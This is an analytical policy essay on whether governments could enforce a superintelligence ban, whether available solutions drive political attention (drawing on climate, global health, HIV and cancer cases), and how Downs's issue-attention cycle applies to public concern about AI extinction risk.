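*State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025) applies the typology to hearings on two Arizona energy bills, one of which stopped cities from restricting natural gas in new buildings. Downsides made up 49.2% of the delay arguments and surrender only 4.9%, with no doomism. One example coded as surrender is closer to complacency than to despair: a utility representative said her company's customers were so satisfied that any change would be risky. Both bills passed, although their supporters hardly ever appealed to futility.

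Opponents of climate policy make futility claims, but the evidence that these claims delay anything is weak. Experiments that vary the message would test this better.

### Could governments enforce a ban on AI?

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence say that nobody could verify it, that China would not comply, and that progress is inevitable.

Verification is hardest when a project is small. At the prices and speeds that MIRI uses, a thousand hidden H100 chips would cost about $31 million. Running at full capacity, they would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take them 32 years. But if better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after a little over four years the same chips could match the result of that run in four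 months. A government could hide a thousand chips in a warehouse, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that its armed forces use. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the four-year figure assumes research continues at its present pace, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. If improvement slowed from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the same hundredfold gain would take about 11 years. A secret project would also have to avoid detection for that long. If spies, inspectors and whistleblowers together had a 20% chance each year of exposing it, it would have a 41% chance of lasting four years undetected, but only a 9% chance of lasting 11. These numbers are invented, but they show that a ban doesn't need perfect verification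 to delay or deter a cheat.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the policy provides some evidence for both sides. Officials can evidently trace enough chips to think the policy worthwhile. But US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them, and a thousand chips is a small number to smuggle.

The claim that China would not comply can mean that China would refuse to join or that it would join and cheat. Refusal is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a poor one to an agreement that binds neither country until both have joined, because the United States would lose little by proposing it. Cheating is a more serious worry, but that is again a dispute about verification. Chinese officials have the same reasons to doubt American promises. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, although signing it committed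 China to very little.

Altman argues that superintelligence is inevitable because its benefits are large and costs are falling. His argument makes it likely that somebody will build it eventually, but does not show that the timing can't be changed. People who say AI "can't be stopped" often seem to conclude that it can't be slowed either, yet gaining time is the main reason MIRI wants a ban.

Verification is the most serious of the three objections, and it applies more strongly to a permanent ban than to a halt of several years. Algorithms improve and hidden chips accumulate, so a ban that works in its third year may fail in its fifteenth.

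### Telling an argument from a tactic

Lamb and colleagues say that an argument becomes a delay argument when it misrepresents, creates hostility instead of consensus, or implies that action is impossible. The last criterion is too broad, because some actions are impossible and people must be able to say so. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023) replied in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay* that researchers need to pay attention to context.

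A person's motive for making a claim doesn't affect whether it is true. A councillor who hates spending money may still be right about the pump, so the engineer should check his claim before anyone discusses his motives. After that, the best guide to his motives is probably how he responds when someone answers him. A sincere critic of verification can say what would change his mind, such as a method for detecting a thousand hidden chips. If a critic is offered that method and instead objects about China, and then about the cost to American business, verification was probably never his reason.

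It also helps to check whether someone who says nothing can be done applies the same standard to policies he likes. The claim is suspect if it comes from an official who defends chip export controls but says that governments cannot possibly keep track of chips. It is also suspect if it comes from someone who spent years denying that AI was dangerous, never supported any action, and then announced that the danger was real but it was too late. A sincere pessimist who accepts the danger would normally want to try something else, even a partial measure.

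None of these signs is conclusive. People do change their minds, and a critic can have several honest objections.

### Do pessimists supply material to opponents?

If a well-known researcher says that alignment is hopeless, an opponent of regulation could quote her to argue that safety rules are a waste of money. Clear documented cases of this are hard to find. One likely reason is that the opponent would have to accept that superintelligence may kill everyone, which most people who want no regulation would rather deny.

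In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen argued against concern about AI risk without drawing on the pessimists' despair about alignment. He rejected the idea that AI would want to kill people, called the movement concerned about AI risk a "cult", and cited proposals for airstrikes on data centres as proof of its extremism. He then described Chinese dominance in AI as the real risk. In Cobb and Ross's terms, this is mostly an attack on the group, and the pessimists had supplied the material for it by proposing such a drastic remedy.

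Their warnings have also encouraged some of the people building AI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, partly by getting people interested in it. But those people were interested in how powerful AI might become, not in the claim that nobody could align it.

Pessimists may do more damage by dismissing partial measures. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, argued that supporters of climate action can also delay it, for example by insisting on transformational change and rejecting incremental change. Yudkowsky's dismissal of anything short of an effective treaty carries the same risk. A lobbyist trying to defeat an audit bill could quote him to show that even the people most worried about AI think the bill is worthless, without admitting that AI is dangerous.

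## Does an available solution raise an issue's chance of attention?

Telling officials that nothing can be done about a problem will make them drop it only if they care whether it has a solution. Kingdon concluded from his interviews that they do care. The best evidence since then comes from comparing problems that received attention with those that did not, and from a few experiments on politicians.

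### How rarely researchers test the claim

DeLeo and colleagues sorted 334 studies that use Kingdon's framework by policy area, country and method. They did not count how many had examined each part of the framework, so their review does not show how many tested the effect of an available solution. The number of studies published each year rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022, but only 12 of the 334 dealt with technology.

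A typical application of the multiple streams framework starts with an adopted policy and works backwards. Such a case already has a problem, a proposal and favourable politics, so it cannot show what would have happened without the proposal. Engler and Herweg (2019), in *Of barriers to entry for medium and large n multiple streams applications*, discuss the complaint that researchers rarely test the framework on larger samples. Studies that do may measure something other than attention. *Using the Multiple Streams Framework to Connect Policy Adoption to Implementation* (Fowler, 2022) covered 20 years of US states carrying out federal environmental policy, but it measured what governments produced rather than which subjects they took seriously.

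*Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (DeLeo and Chow, 2024) is a rare attempt to measure all three streams together. It tracks attention to climate change adaptation in Massachusetts, using a news service that covers the state government in great detail. It combines a statistical model of event counts with a close reading of how events unfolded. Changes in attention came largely from politics, in particular the election of a Republican governor.

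This counts slightly against the idea that solutions drive attention. But Massachusetts had sea walls and building codes both before and after that election. Because the availability of solutions hardly varied, it cannot explain much here, even if it matters. A better test would compare solvable problems with unsolvable ones.

It also needs a definition of "problem" that doesn't assume problems can be solved. Like Wildavsky, Signé includes solvability in the definition, describing public feedback or a major event as drawing attention to "a problem solvable by policymakers".

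### Diseases with and without an agreed remedy

Global health offers better comparisons, because researchers can estimate how many people a disease kills and whether doctors can treat it. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman has studied why some health problems get money and attention while others do not. In *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives* (2007), he and Stephanie Smith proposed 11 factors to explain the difference, one of which was whether effective remedies exist. Others included how united the experts are, how good the available figures are and how severe the harm is.

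Their main case was deaths in childbirth, then about half a million a year. International agencies had launched a campaign against them in 1987, but the issue was still a low priority 20 years later. The problem was solvable, since rich countries had almost eliminated such deaths decades earlier. However, the campaign at first favoured training traditional birth attendants and screening pregnant women for risk. Evidence then suggested that neither did much good. Specialists spent years arguing about what to recommend instead, and in the mid-1990s they still disagreed about which of several plans health ministers should adopt.

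Shiffman and colleagues later compared six problems in three pairs, in a set of studies published in 2016.

| Pair | Global response | Remedies available |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and alcohol | A binding treaty on tobacco in 2003; a non-binding strategy on alcohol in 2010 | Taxes and limits on sales and advertising for both |
| Tuberculosis and pneumonia | A global partnership on tuberculosis from about 2000; a global action plan on pneumonia in 2009 | Antibiotics for both, and vaccines against some causes of pneumonia |
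| Deaths of mothers and of newborns | A campaign for mothers from 1987; little attention to newborns until about 2000 | Skilled care at birth for both |

Both problems in each pair had remedies, so having a remedy cannot explain the difference between them. Pneumonia is especially hard to reconcile with the neglect view because it killed more young children than any other infectious disease and was simple to treat. The antibiotics for one child cost less than a dollar, whereas a tuberculosis patient needed about six months of drugs.

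Shiffman and colleagues concluded that advocates do best when they agree on the problem and its solution, give convincing reasons to act, and find allies outside the health sector. Tuberculosis specialists had done this well. In the mid-1990s the World Health Organization began promoting a standard package of diagnosis, supervised treatment and record-keeping. Ministers could now adopt a single, named plan, although the drugs in it were not new.

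The history of newborn deaths supports the neglect view better. Many officials had assumed that saving newborns required intensive care units, which poor countries could not afford. In 1999, a trial in rural India reported that village health workers trained to care for babies at home had cut newborn deaths by 62%. Global attention grew quickly after that. But the Gates Foundation also began funding a large newborn programme in 2000, and funding on that scale can attract attention to an issue whether or not it has an available solution.

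Another of Shiffman's studies from 2007 compared how much priority Guatemala, Honduras, India, Indonesia and Nigeria gave to maternal deaths. All five could draw on the same medical knowledge, yet Honduras made these deaths a high priority in the 1990s and Nigeria did not. Clear policy proposals were one of nine factors that he thought explained such differences, along with political transitions and competition from other diseases.

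These studies suggest that agreement on a solution helps an issue get attention, but that having a solution is not enough. They provide less evidence about problems with no solution, because Shiffman and colleagues chose problems that organised groups were already working on. The researchers also already knew how much attention each problem had received when they judged how tractable it was.

### Proposals and the people who bring them

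For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Charli Carpenter and colleagues ran focus groups asking about 40 practitioners how they choose causes. The practitioners came from organisations concerned with human security, meaning the protection of people from war, abuse and similar threats. They mentioned the person promoting a cause, the organisation considering it, the wider political context, the cause itself, and relations among the organisations in the field. When they assessed particular causes, they talked most consistently about the cause itself and relations among the organisations.

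"The cause itself" includes whether the problem has a workable remedy, who the victims are and how sensitive the subject is. Relations among organisations include whether another group already covers the problem and whether a leading organisation has endorsed it. For example, campaigners were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by the late 2000s, with the 1997 treaty against landmines as an obvious model. The cause spread quickly only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012, although the proposed remedy had hardly changed.

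Focus groups show how practitioners explain their choices, and people may rather say that a cause was unworkable than admit that a rival organisation had already taken it up. The autonomous weapons case at least suggests that a proposal can wait for years until the right organisation supports it.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland similarly compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes and hurricanes. Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised community around earthquakes, and in 1977 Congress had set up a national programme to reduce earthquake damage. Hurricanes struck more often but had no comparable community. Experts used congressional hearings after earthquakes to press for better building standards and research, while discussion after hurricanes was mostly about relief.

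Two disasters in 1989 show the difference. Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in September, and the Loma Prieta earthquake hit northern California less than four weeks later. Each caused billions of dollars of damage. Congress strengthened the earthquake programme the next year but did not create a national programme to reduce windstorm damage until 2004.

Builders in 1989 already knew how to make roofs more resistant to wind, but there were no organised experts to promote technical solutions to hurricane damage. *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) cites Birkland's finding that disasters produce sustained attention only where organised interests can use them. The paper reviews secondary accounts of ten complex American problems and describes critical infrastructure, ocean health and terrorism as having weakly developed publics. After the Deepwater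 Horizon oil spill, for instance, policymakers concentrated on BP's payments to local economies, although the spill was equally a problem of ocean health.

May and colleagues argue that without advocates, officials see little benefit in dealing with a problem and have little to base a solution on. Advocates therefore supply both pressure and proposals, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. If Congress pays more attention to earthquakes than to hurricanes, that may be because engineers have a plan or because they contact their representatives. MIRI likewise has both a draft treaty and staff who talk to legislators, so a rise in attention to its views would not show that the treaty was responsible.

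### HIV treatment before and after the price fell

Some of these difficulties disappear when the solution to a single problem suddenly changes, since the problem and many of its advocates stay the same. In 1996 researchers showed that a combination of drugs could keep people with HIV alive, but it cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, more than governments in poor countries could pay. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered such a combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year.

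Major decisions followed quickly. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in January 2002. A year later President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years, mostly for Africa. He said the price of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300, which "places a tremendous possibility within our grasp". Politicians seldom say so plainly that a new solution is a reason to act. The number of people receiving treatment in poorer countries rose from about 400,000 at the end of 2003 to 1.3 million two years later.

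But the UN Security Council had already debated AIDS in Africa in January 2000, more than a year before Cipla's offer. That July, campaigners and scientists at a conference in Durban demanded treatment for people who could not afford it. AIDS was therefore on the governmental agenda while most patients still could not get treatment, and mass treatment reached the decision agenda after the price fell. This fits Kingdon's claim better than the stronger claim that attention depends on a known solution.

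Cheap drugs did not convince everyone that treatment was feasible. In June 2001 Andrew Natsios, head of the US government's aid agency, argued that many Africans could not take the drugs on time because they did not use clocks. A 2006 review found that about 77% of patients in African studies took their drugs adequately, compared with 55% in North American ones. Officials respond to how feasible they believe a solution is, and they can badly overestimate or underestimate its feasibility.

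Drug prices fell in the same years that American evangelicals became more interested in AIDS and the US government increasingly treated the epidemic as a security threat. Bush might have proposed a large prevention and care programme even if the drugs had stayed expensive, though probably not one that promised to treat two million people.

### When attention comes first

Cipla's offer was partly a result of the attention the issue already had. Campaigners had spent years attacking the large drug companies' prices and patents, and Cipla made its offer to one of the charities involved. The price fall then increased support for treatment further.

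Attention can lead to solutions, which could mislead a researcher who only compared problems with and without solutions. Suppose officials choose 20 of 100 problems to pay attention to, without checking whether any has a solution. They fund specialists to work on those 20, and half are solved within ten years, compared with a tenth of the other 80. Officials are then paying attention to 10 of the 18 problems with a solution, or 56%, and 10 of the 82 without one, or 12%. A solution appears to make attention more than four times as likely, even though it had no effect on which problems officials chose.

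Checking whether the solution or the attention came first helps only somewhat, because advocates may prepare solutions before an issue gets attention (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). For example, an engineer who expects a wet winter may design a pump in the autumn. If the underpass floods in January and the council takes an interest, the flood will have drawn its attention, even though the pump design came first.

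Hepatitis C comes closer to a clean test because a better treatment arrived for reasons that had little to do with attention from governments in poor countries. In late 2013, US regulators approved a new drug that, combined with others, cured most patients with few side effects. The companies that developed it mainly wanted sales in rich countries. Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, negotiated a large discount in 2014 and screened about 50 million people in 2018 and 2019. But it had already set up a national treatment programme in 2006, when the available drugs were much less effective and harder to tolerate. Here too, the better solution seems to have led to a much larger programme for a problem that already had the government's attention.

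### Experiments on politicians

Experiments avoid reverse causation because the researcher decides who receives which message. In an experiment for *What Draws Politicians' Attention?* (2018), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues gave roughly 400 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel short pieces of information and varied the framing. Politicians were more inclined to pay attention when the information involved political conflict or presented the matter as a political responsibility.

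The second result is relevant to claims that a problem is unsolvable, because politicians may feel less responsible for something they cannot change. But a politician can be responsible for a problem that has no solution, and can consider a solvable problem someone else's job. Walgrave and colleagues did not vary whether the problem had a solution, and their survey measured only what politicians said they would do.

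For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others gave expert information about it, with an emphasis on either ethical or economic issues. The researchers then recorded whether legislators' offices clicked on links to further material or signed up for an online event. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than an email that mainly introduced the think tank.

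This shows that an outside group can get legislators to look at AI policy without a technical briefing. No legislator received a message saying that nobody could make AI safe, so it does not show that they would look at a problem described as unsolvable. A click also takes very little attention compared with a hearing, which takes weeks of work, and the person who clicked may have been an intern.

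So neither experiment tests the neglect view. At most, they make it less likely that only solvability matters, because other features of a message changed politicians' responses.

### Unsolved problems that held attention

Cancer was on the decision agenda in 1971, although doctors could not cure most advanced cases. In January, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure. The Senate passed its version of the National Cancer Act by 79 votes to 1, and Nixon signed the final act in December. It authorised about $1.6 billion over three years.

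A defender of the neglect view could reasonably say that research funding was the attached solution, because the Act gave legislators a specific sum and a specific organisation to vote for. Campaigners had also described the problem as solvable. In December 1969 they published a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", and they hoped for a cure by 1976.

But many scientists doubted that money would produce a cure. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The Act counts as a solution if a measure only has to persuade politicians that they are making progress, but it does not clearly count if specialists must expect the measure to prevent most of the harm.

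The option of funding research also cannot explain why governments choose some unsolved problems and not others, because they can fund research on almost any of them. Heart disease killed more than twice as many Americans as cancer in 1971, and scientists could have used more money for that too, but Congress did not pass a similar act for heart and lung disease until 1972. Cancer probably came first because people feared it more and because the campaigner Mary Lasker and her allies were unusually good at lobbying.

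Alzheimer's disease is a more recent example. Congress passed the National Alzheimer's Project Act without opposition in December 2010, when no drug could slow the disease. The plan that followed aimed to prevent and effectively treat it by 2025. Annual federal research spending rose from under $500 million to more than $3 billion in about ten years. Congress did not lose interest during this period, although the government missed its goal.

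In both cases legislators had heard that nobody had found a solution yet, but they had not heard from most experts that a solution was impossible. The cases therefore count against the idea that officials ignore problems until somebody has solved them, but they offer little evidence about problems that experts call hopeless.

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of "mad cow disease", is a little closer to a hopeless case. When the British government announced in March 1996 that people had probably caught the disease from infected cattle, doctors had no treatment and no realistic prospect of one. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef, and over the following years Britain slaughtered millions of cattle. Officials could not help people already dying, but they could try to prevent new infections. This is redirection, although nobody had to give up on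 a cure first.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, offer an explanation for cases like these. They argue that Kingdon had in mind officials with too much information and too many possible solutions, but that with a new virus or technology, officials may have so little information that specialists cannot say whether any proposal would work. Governments then use what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call ad-hoc solutions, such as the precautionary principle, which favours restricting something until there is evidence that it is safe. Their examples include the European moratorium on genetically modified crops.

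On this account, officials cannot judge technical feasibility, so they rely more on their values and on what the public will support. Hemesath and Wenzelburger still expect politicians to avoid poorly understood problems most of the time, because acting on them is risky. Officials are more likely to act if a sudden event makes the problem prominent, or if something new seems to threaten health, the environment or established values. In such cases, trusted experts are expected to have more influence than usual, because little evidence exists to contradict them.

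Superintelligence fits this description fairly well, since it is new, its danger is hard to measure, and some prominent scientists fear it. If Hemesath and Wenzelburger are right, a lack of technical solutions need not prevent restrictions. But their argument is theoretical, and they chose to illustrate it with cases in which governments acted. A list of new technologies that governments did not restrict under similar uncertainty would be a useful check.

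### A study that would settle the matter

The most direct test would send legislators information about the same harm and vary only what they learned about its solution. Four versions would cover the main possibilities:

- specialists have a solution that they expect to work;
- nobody has found a solution yet;
- specialists think no technical solution is possible;
- specialists think no technical solution is possible, but that forbidding the activity would prevent the harm.

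A large fall in interest from the first version to the second would support the strong form of the neglect view. A fall only at the third would suggest that officials tolerate problems that have no solution yet, but not problems described as unsolvable. A recovery at the fourth would be evidence of redirection.

The researchers should measure something more demanding than clicks, such as whether a legislator accepts a meeting, asks for a draft bill or raises the subject in committee. If 10% of offices would accept a meeting after the first message and 7% after another, the researchers would need about 1,350 offices in each group, or 5,400 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the study is possible but would have to include most of them.

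The messages would also have to be true, so researchers should not tell one legislator that a problem has a solution and another that it does not when they know which is correct. They could choose a problem that some qualified specialists think is solvable and others do not, such as technical alignment, and send each group an accurate statement of the opinion of one specialist, with equal credentials on both sides. Legislators in the same chamber talk to each other, so it would be safer to send everyone in a chamber the same message. That would reduce the effective sample size, because colleagues tend to respond alike.

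An experiment of this kind could show whether solvability affects a legislator's first response, but not whether it keeps a problem on the agenda for ten years. Testing the long-term effect would require following perhaps 200 problems over several decades, including ones that nobody in government ever took up. Each year, specialists would rate whether a workable solution existed and whether experts agreed on it, without knowing how much attention the problem was getting. Other researchers would count hearings, official statements and votes separately, since solvability may affect the governmental and decision agendas differently.

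The most informative cases would be solutions that appeared or failed for reasons unrelated to government interest, such as a drug developed for a different disease or a promising method that turned out not to work. Failures would be especially useful because nearly all the existing evidence concerns problems that became easier to solve, whereas the question about AI is what happens when legislators come to believe a problem is harder than they had thought.

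## Does interest fall once the cost of a solution is clear?

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the public loses interest in a problem once it learns how hard the problem would be to solve. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. The cycle concerns the public agenda, but officials have less reason to keep working on a problem when voters stop asking about it.

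### Downs's five stages

1. **Pre-problem.** The condition exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
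4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.**
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but still more than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes created in the meantime usually survive.

In stage three, people learn that solving the problem would take sacrifices as well as money. Downs pointed out that many problems come from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Cars cause smog, for example, but their owners want to keep driving. He thought Americans began by assuming that technology could solve almost any problem without anyone giving anything up, and then found out that it usually can't. In the flooded town, people sign a petition for a pump, and then the engineer reports that only a new storm drain or a permanent road closure would work. The drain would use up six years of the roads budget,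 and the closure would lengthen many of the petitioners' commutes.

Downs expected some people to get discouraged, some to find the problem threatening and stop themselves thinking about it, and others to get bored. Most would feel a mixture of these. Meanwhile, another issue is usually reaching stage two, and its novelty attracts the attention the first is losing.

A researcher who says that nobody will align superintelligence in time rules out a technological fix from the start. Downs did not discuss this case, but on his account it could take the public straight to stage three without the enthusiasm of stage two, and the issue might never become prominent. But people who were never promised an easy answer have less reason to be disappointed later.

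He did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to have three features:

- most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does;
- the arrangements that cause it bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority;
- it is not exciting in itself, or no longer is.

The danger from superintelligence has the second feature, since AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology. It partly has the first, because it threatens everyone but nobody has suffered from it yet. The third fits badly, at least while companies keep releasing surprising new systems.

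Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues. *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018) lists his reasons, including that people could see pollution, that they could blame it on a few rich and powerful villains, and that an industry was growing to clean it up. People cannot see superintelligence, but critics of AI companies have many rich and powerful people to blame, and the audits that Illinois will require should create an industry with an interest in AI safety.

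### Changes in US federal agencies, 1933 to 1982

Downs based the cycle on his impression of how issues had come and gone, without measuring attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. It used the government's official manual to record when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, then sorted the 2,071 changes by policy area and decade.

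Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Changes in environmental policy were the most concentrated, with 67% (22 of 33) in the 1970s. Changes in natural resources policy were the least concentrated, with a first peak of 26% in the 1930s, a low of 8% in the 1950s and a second peak of 29% in the 1970s. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, and welfare and transport in the 1960s.

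Peters and Hogwood could not tell whether activity on the environment, Downs's own example, later declined, because it peaked in the last period they covered.

For areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, they reported that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that issues seldom return to their earlier obscurity. But they included education, although their own table puts its peak in the 1970s, and they left housing out of their list of areas where activity rose, although housing peaked in the 1940s. Their periods also differ in length, because the "1930s" lasts less than seven years and the "1970s" runs to mid-1982. Converting their counts into changes per year gives a more mixed result.

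| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two, but it stayed well above zero in all five. The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence.

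Organisational change is an imperfect measure of attention. A government can reorganise its departments without changing policy, and it can change policy without reorganising. Peters and Hogwood give the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which took a very different approach to the environment with no significant change in its structure. Closing an agency also counts as activity, even if it closed because everyone had lost interest. Congress can hold hearings on a subject for ten years without creating an agency. Peters and Hogwood preferred organisations to budgets because creating an organisation takes an explicit decision, whereas spending can rise simply because more people qualify for a benefit. Their measure is therefore closer to the decision agenda than to the public agenda, which Downs had described.

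Peters and Hogwood made a rough check against public opinion using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve areas they could compare, public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade. In four, activity peaked a decade later, and in welfare it peaked a decade earlier. Agencies seem to follow public concern, at least loosely. But the study did not test Downs's explanation for why interest declines, because a decade is much too long a unit for dating a loss of interest that may take a few months, and Peters and Hogwood had no measure of when people learned what a solution would cost.

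### Whether costs become clear before or after agencies exist

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not say whether stage three comes before or after the government responds. People often learn the costs only after a law has passed and officials are trying to carry it out.

Suppose the town learns the price of the storm drain while the council is still only talking about the flooding. If people then get discouraged, no office will be there to keep raising the problem. But if the council has already set up a flood office with three employees, those employees will still be there next winter, with jobs to protect and a reason to bring up the underpass. The people they help will also object if the council tries to close the office.

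This gives partial measures on AI an advantage that has little to do with how much harm they prevent. Laws such as Illinois's will produce auditors, incident reports and officials who read them before anyone has had to bear the cost of a halt in AI development. MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, sets out the restrictions in detail before any institution exists to keep attention on the issue if people find them too costly.

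### Later tests on news coverage

Later researchers mostly measured attention directly, by counting news stories. The 2015 handbook chapter *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, by Gupta and Jenkins-Smith, separates attention from opinion, since people can still think pollution is bad long after they stop reading about it. Critics have complained that Downs described too many stages, ignored how one issue can raise or lower attention to another, and underestimated how much new institutions can sustain interest.

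Researchers disagree about whether the cycle exists. Michael Howlett wrote in 2000 that empirical studies had found no evidence of it, but Fortunato and Penteado disagree and cite several studies that did. In one of these, Katherine McComas and James Shanahan (1999) analysed coverage of global warming in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995. Stories about the dangers of warming were more prominent while coverage was growing, and stories about the economics of dealing with it became more prominent once coverage had levelled off or begun to fall.

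This is probably the best evidence for stage three, because costs became prominent about when Downs would have predicted. But the timing does not show that the focus on costs caused the decline. Editors may have turned to economics because the danger was no longer news, and we cannot tell from the two newspapers' coverage whether readers were discouraged.

Attention to climate change also recovered. *The Interactions of Social Norms about Climate Change* (2022) presents a monthly index of how often leading American and European newspapers used the phrase "climate change", which has repeated peaks. Downs allowed for occasional revivals, but a problem that keeps returning to the front page after decades of argument about its cost is not a very good example of his cycle. The American and European indices have a correlation of 0.947, even though the European Union has had a carbon market since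 2005 and the US Congress has never passed one. If learning the cost of climate policy had been the main influence on coverage, the two would probably have differed more. (A shared upward trend can produce a high correlation on its own, so this is only weak evidence.)

### Cost, rival issues and boredom

Interest can rise and fall without anyone learning about costs. *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) describes a simulation in which popular items attract more attention, but all items compete for a limited amount of it. Each item rises and then falls as others replace it, even though the model doesn't include problems or the costs of solving them. A graph of news stories that rises and falls is therefore not evidence for stage three.

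To separate the causes, researchers would have to look at when interest falls, who loses it and what brings it back. If cost is responsible, interest should fall after people learn the cost, fall most among those who would pay, and recover if someone finds a cheaper remedy. AIDS treatment fits the prediction about recovery fairly well, since governments committed large sums soon after drug prices collapsed. If a rival issue is responsible, interest should start to fall when the rival appears, whether or not anyone has discussed costs. If boredom is responsible, interest should decline gradually while nothing new is happening and recover after a fresh event, even if the solution is as expensive as before.

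These causes can also combine. People who are discouraged about one problem may be quicker to take an interest in another, and Downs expected this to happen.

### Attention to AI risk since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a continuous count, from 2023 to late 2026, of how often newspapers or members of Congress mention the risk of human extinction from AI. Most of the available figures cover a single period or a different subject:

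- *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger in 37.7% of news articles on AI before the release of ChatGPT and 44.8% afterwards.
- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of a sample of North American coverage of AI's harms, and in 9.0% of the European sample.
- *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to find and score statements by every member of Congress. About 20 took artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most mental tasks) seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151.
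- *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. This is a proper series, but it covers any risk from AI, and companies disclose risks partly for legal reasons.

The most useful polling series tracks how concerned Americans are that AI will end the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, from a few days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov asked again that November, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

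| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Commentators argued most intensely about the drawbacks of a pause in the spring of 2023, when critics said it would give up the benefits of AI and help China catch up. Concern fell by only three points between April and November. Officials became more interested over the same months, holding Senate hearings, a UN Security Council meeting and the Bletchley summit. So there is little sign that debating the drawbacks of a pause reduced interest in AI risk.

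The larger fall, of seven points, came over the following year. Midway through that year, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported on people who thought the danger was getting too little attention. The lowest result came about three weeks after a presidential election, which suggests that rival issues or boredom contributed more to the fall than cost did. YouGov had also switched from one-day polls to smaller surveys lasting several days, which may explain some of the difference.

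Concern then returned to 43% by June 2025, although a pause would have required no less sacrifice than before. If anything, more people stood to lose from a pause. By then about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, and 51% of those users expected AI to be good for society. On Downs's account, concern should have fallen, not risen, as the benefits spread to more people.

In 2026, events seem to have affected interest more than costs did. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes much of Congress's interest that autumn to attacks carried out by AI systems. Peters and Hogwood had already distinguished attention cycles that begin with a war or an energy crisis from the kind Downs described, and did not expect the two to develop in the same way.

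However, YouGov's question measures opinion, and few people concerned about extinction treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. This implies roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

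Downs might have said that these voters were discouraged or were suppressing the thought. They may also think that extinction is far off, or have answered a strange question without much conviction. Similarly, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% of Americans in any month between April and September 2026 named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

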